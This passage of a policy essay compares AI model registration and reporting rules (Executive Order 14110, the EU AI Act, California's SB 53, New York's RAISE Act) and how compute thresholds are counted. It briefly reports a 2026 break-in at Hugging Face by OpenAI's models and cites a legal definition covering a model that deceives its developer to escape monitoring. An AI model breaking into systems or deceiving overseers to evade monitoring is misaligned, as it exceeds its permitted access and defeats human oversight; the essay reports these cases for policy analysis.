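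The proposal would have made it illegal to use an unregistered model as well as to offer one. A hospital buying a chatbot would therefore ask the supplier for proof of registration, much as an investment firm asks a client for a Legal Entity Identifier. A developer that filed false information could lose its registration and therefore its law-abiding customers, a much more serious threat than a fine for a company that depends on sales.

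Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly expected nearly everyone who registered to mean no harm, and thought a developer who didn't register would deserve a closer look. Justice Department officials hoped to use Remote ID to sort drones in the same way. This approach should work better for large models, since officials are more likely to notice when a company is missing from a registry than when a hobbyist is.

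They also suggested that the government might start under existing laws, such as export controls. The FAA relied on old general powers to register hobbyists' drones, and it lost in court.

### The American reporting rule

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, signed on 30 October 2023, also relied on an existing law, the Defense Production Act of 1950. It required companies that were developing, or intended to develop, the most powerful models to report their training plans and security, who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training, which are enough to run it), and the results of safety tests. The duty applied to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, or more than 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences such as DNA. Companies also had to report very large computing clusters.

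On 9 September 2024, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed requiring companies to report quarterly on covered AI training runs. A company would file if it had carried out such a run or planned one within six months, so the government would learn about some models before they existed. The bureau expected the requirement to apply to no more than 15 companies.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before the bureau had made its rule final, so the quarterly reports never began. The government had already collected some information. The Biden White House announced in January 2024 that it had compelled developers to report, and the bureau ran a pilot survey later that year, but it did not publish the answers or the names of the companies that responded. Outsiders can't tell how complete the reports were or whether officials used them.

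Critics had questioned whether a Cold War defence law could support such reports, but the order was revoked before any court ruled on this. The episode is therefore poor evidence about whether developers will register, though it does show how easily a register based on an executive order can be ended.

### What developers must file now

The European Union's AI Act contains the nearest thing to a model register now in force. A provider must notify the European Commission within two weeks of learning that a general-purpose model has used, or will use, more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The Act presumes that such a model poses "systemic risk", meaning it could do serious harm across the EU. The provider can argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can reject the argument. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models in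 August 2026, according to the Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*.

The Commission must also publish a list of these models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets, according to the Act's text on the law firm Hannes Snellman's site. The Act sets no deadline for the first version, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published one. The AI Office can act on notifications without a public list, but customers can't check whether a model is listed unless the list is public.

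California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, does not create a register. It requires developers of "frontier" models, defined as those trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, to publish a report on their own websites each time they release such a model. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of the risks from using their models internally.

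*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) defends this approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but makes them disclose evidence that the government can check. Cuéllar, who co-wrote the registry proposal, also worked on this report before he joined Anthropic. Scattered disclosures made New York City's hiring law hard to monitor, but that law covers a huge number of employers, while a researcher could check the websites of 15 AI developers in an afternoon.

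New York State's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, goes further. It uses the same 10²⁶ and $500 million thresholds, and a developer above both may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing a disclosure statement. EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026) reports that a new state office had opened registration by mid-November.

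The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) requires the statement to give a developer's business names, its addresses and three contacts. A privately held company must also name everyone who owns at least 5% of it, or did in the past five years. Developers must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially. The office will publish a list of the developers that have filed.

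The ownership question would help with a problem the FCC has with phone companies, whose owners can return under a new name after a ban. The question is much weaker for companies listed on a stock exchange, which must name only owners of 50% or more.

New York will register companies, though, not models. Developers won't have to say in the statement which models they have trained or how large those models are. Someone who wants to know how a particular model performed in safety tests will have to look for the developer's report, as in California.

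A developer that fails to file faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, plus its unpaid share of the office's costs. The daily penalty comes to $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of revenue for even the smallest company covered. The attorney general can also seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*. The version the legislature first passed had penalties of $10 million to $30 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *What Businesses Need to Know About California’s AI Safety Law*.

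The office is small. It got its first full-time hire in September, according to *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces* (Spangler, 2026). But it may have only about a dozen statements to process, whereas the FCC at one point received a million CB applications a month.

### Why developers are easier to register than agents

A model developer has offices and investors, wants its name to be known, and outlasts most agents by years. Most prominent agents rely on the same few model families, so a register with a handful of entries could cover the developers of those models.

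Developers also depend on other companies. A developer that rents its chips must place an enormous order with a cloud provider, which could ask for a registration number before starting the job. This check would miss Google and other large developers that own their data centres, but they still need customers.

None of the current laws uses these gatekeepers. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes that SB 53 and the RAISE Act place duties only on developers, whereas an earlier California bill, SB 1047, would also have placed duties on companies that supply computing power. The governor vetoed that bill in 2024. Customers will be able to check New York's published list to see whether a supplier has filed, but they will not be required to.

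This matters less than it did for CB radio, because a large developer can't easily hide. However, a developer can conceal how much computation it used, and the legal duties depend on that figure.

### How the laws count operations

For an ordinary language model, engineers estimate the computation for the first stage of training with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the numbers that the model learns, and tokens are the pieces of text it learns from. Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take about 6 × 10²⁵ operations, which is well over the EU's threshold but under the American one. If the developer then used another 5 × 10²⁵ operations on reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and gets rewards for success, the total would be 1.1 × 10²⁶ and the American laws would apply too.

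They apply because both states count later stages of training toward the total. According to the law firm Davis Polk, California's total includes fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications. New York's text is nearly the same.

| Law | What gets an entry | Threshold | Operations counted | Other trigger |
|---|---|---:|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Training runs and large clusters | 10²⁶ | Training | 10²³ for mainly biological data |
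| EU AI Act | Model | 10²⁵ | All training, including fine-tuning and making synthetic data | Commission can designate a model |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing; developers publish reports | 10²⁶ | Original training and later modifications | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developer with revenue above $500 million | 10²⁶ | Same as California | None |

Synthetic data is text that one model writes to train another. When a huge model writes the text for a much smaller one, the smaller model may perform far better than expected from its own training computation. The EU counts the computation used to generate the text toward the smaller model's total. The American definitions don't mention it, so a developer could reasonably leave it out.

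Only the EU can also cover a capable model below its threshold. The Commission can designate one because of its abilities or its reach, for example if it has 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The revenue test in the American laws can only exempt companies, so a well-funded laboratory with no product could train a model using far more than 10²⁶ operations and still not have to register in New York, though it would have to report serious incidents.

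### Frontier models below the line

In December 2026, Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most of the Claude models the company released that year were trained with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. Some of them had advanced the frontier of AI capabilities. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Sam McCandlish, another co-founder, attributed many recent gains to better algorithms and said that outsiders generally overestimated the company's computing needs.

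According to backslashN (2026) in the LessWrong post *backslashN's Shortform*, the figure includes reinforcement learning, so it is comparable with the legal thresholds. Vladimir Nesov replied that Anthropic's largest models may still exceed 10²⁶. If even one does, Anthropic has to register in New York, because the register lists developers. But it would not have to publish a safety report for each of its smaller models, however capable. The threshold therefore leaves more gaps in the information about models than in the list of companies.

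The disclosure also shows how hard it is for outsiders to tell which models cross a threshold. Developers usually keep these figures secret, and outsiders had been wrong about Anthropic's. If a capable model has no entry, an official can't tell whether its developer broke the law or just trained it efficiently. New York City had the same problem with employers that posted no hiring audit. Lawmakers could require every developer above a certain revenue to declare its largest training run, even if that run fell below the threshold.

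Anthropic has argued since June for lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ FLOPs. McCandlish expects this to affect Anthropic more than most developers because he thinks Anthropic trains models more efficiently. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that 10²⁵ is about a hundredth of what leading models use and would impose costs on smaller firms, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026). His comparison may fit the largest training runs but not most of the year's Claude models. A revenue test would also protect small firms from most of the cost.

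Lowering the computation threshold would only delay the point at which equally capable models fall below it. If better algorithms halve the computation needed for a given ability every six months, a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with 10²⁵ operations in about 20 months.

As chips improve, more models cross any fixed compute threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that 103 to 306 models would exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 would exceed 10²⁶. These forecasts may be too high if outsiders have overestimated other developers' compute as they did Anthropic's. Epoch AI, a research group, also concludes that regulators will have to either handle many models or keep raising the threshold. Raising it would exempt a larger number of compute-efficient models.

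A relative threshold would keep the number of registered models manageable. Kumar and Manning found that a rule covering models within a factor of ten of the largest training run to date would apply to about 15 models a year. But officials would have to know the size of the largest run, and a developer could fall below the threshold because a rival had trained a larger model.

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends using training computation only as a first filter, to decide which models warrant notification and closer examination. It suits this purpose because a developer can calculate it before training starts, when there is no model to test. Regulators would need a capability test as a second filter. They also need to review the compute threshold often. California must reassess its definitions every year from 2027, and a review of the EU threshold was among the Commission's priorities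 for 2026, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026).

### The Hugging Face break-in

Better thresholds might not have brought the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's models under California's SB 53. McCandlish blames the 10²⁶ threshold for the law's failure to cover it. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* that OpenAI asked the state to extend the law to models still in training or evaluation. That suggests the law didn't apply because the models were unreleased.

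Even if the threshold had been 10²⁵ and the models had been on sale, OpenAI might have had no duty to report because of how a reportable incident is defined. In New York's law, which closely follows California's, incidents include those involving death or injury and harm from a "catastrophic risk", which means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single event. A break-in that exposes a company's data would normally meet neither test. A model that deceives its own developer to escape monitoring can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk.

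### Fine-tuned copies and open weights

Some developers publish their models' weights so that anyone can download and change them. New York treats this as deploying the model, so the developer of a frontier model must publish a report when it releases the weights. The developer's entry will remain accurate for years, but the developer can't switch off the copies, watch what people do with them or make anyone install a safer version.

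Modified copies of models will rarely get their own entries. New York's definition of a frontier developer covers only someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations, and fine-tuning takes far less. Under guidelines the Commission issued in July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training computation. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵, and a tiny fraction of that can be enough to remove the model's safety training.

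These exemptions are sensible because a register of every fine-tuned copy would fill up with trivial and abandoned entries, as UDDI did. China's lighter local registration for apps is a compromise between exemption and full registration.

Open weights would also weaken the 2023 proposal's main penalty, which is removal from the register. A hospital would stop using an open-weight model that a government had removed, but a fraudster with a copy would keep using it, and could rename it and alter it slightly so that its checksum no longer matches. An entry for an open-weight model still helps researchers learn how it was built and helps officials count capable models, but it does not help trace harm.

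### Burden, secrecy and licensing

New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, complained that the original RAISE bill would impose "broad compliance obligations on large-scale models without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). In response, the legislature brought the law closer to California's. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' safety frameworks and transparency reports as identical, so a developer can largely prepare them once.

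Registration is a small part of the burden. A company with $500 million in revenue can list its owners and contacts every two years without much trouble. Safety assessments cost more, but a registry doesn't have to require them. The Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, objects that computing cost is a poor sign of danger and that a threshold based on it would cover harmless models. That is a good reason not to impose heavy duties based on the threshold alone, but a short filing does little harm to the developer of a harmless model.

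Keeping the registry secure is a more serious problem, because a database of training methods would attract foreign spies and competitors. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly would keep the weights and data out of it and make the descriptions confidential. New York similarly exempts incident reports and internal risk summaries from its freedom of information law, and will publish only anonymised totals on incidents, starting in 2028.

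If a register is confidential, though, nobody outside the government can correct a false entry, and the register can lapse without anyone noticing, as the federal reports did. The government could at least share entries among its own agencies. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) suggests sending confidential safety reports to other states through a platform that financial regulators already have. Some details may also need less protection than companies have assumed. McCandlish conceded that publishing Anthropic's computing figures would hurt the company competitively, but thought the public interest outweighed that harm.

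Opponents also fear that registration will lead to licensing, in which a developer must wait for permission. They have some grounds for this, since China's filing system already resembles licensing. Hadfield, Cuéllar and O'Reilly also described registration as a foundation for licensing where policymakers see a need for it, though they did not propose a general licence. If the use of unregistered models were banned, officials could close down a product by refusing or cancelling its registration.

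A 2024 proposal by McKernon and colleagues, developed with help from Cuéllar and O'Reilly, would let a developer release its model as soon as it had filed with the registry. Lawmakers could strengthen this by requiring the registry to accept every complete filing and to remove a model only after a hearing.

They could also put any power to stop a dangerous model in a separate law with a much higher threshold. A confidential draft bill from Anthropic would let the US government block a model only if it threatened more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). With a separate law, officials would not need to use a missing or late form as an excuse to stop a model they disliked.
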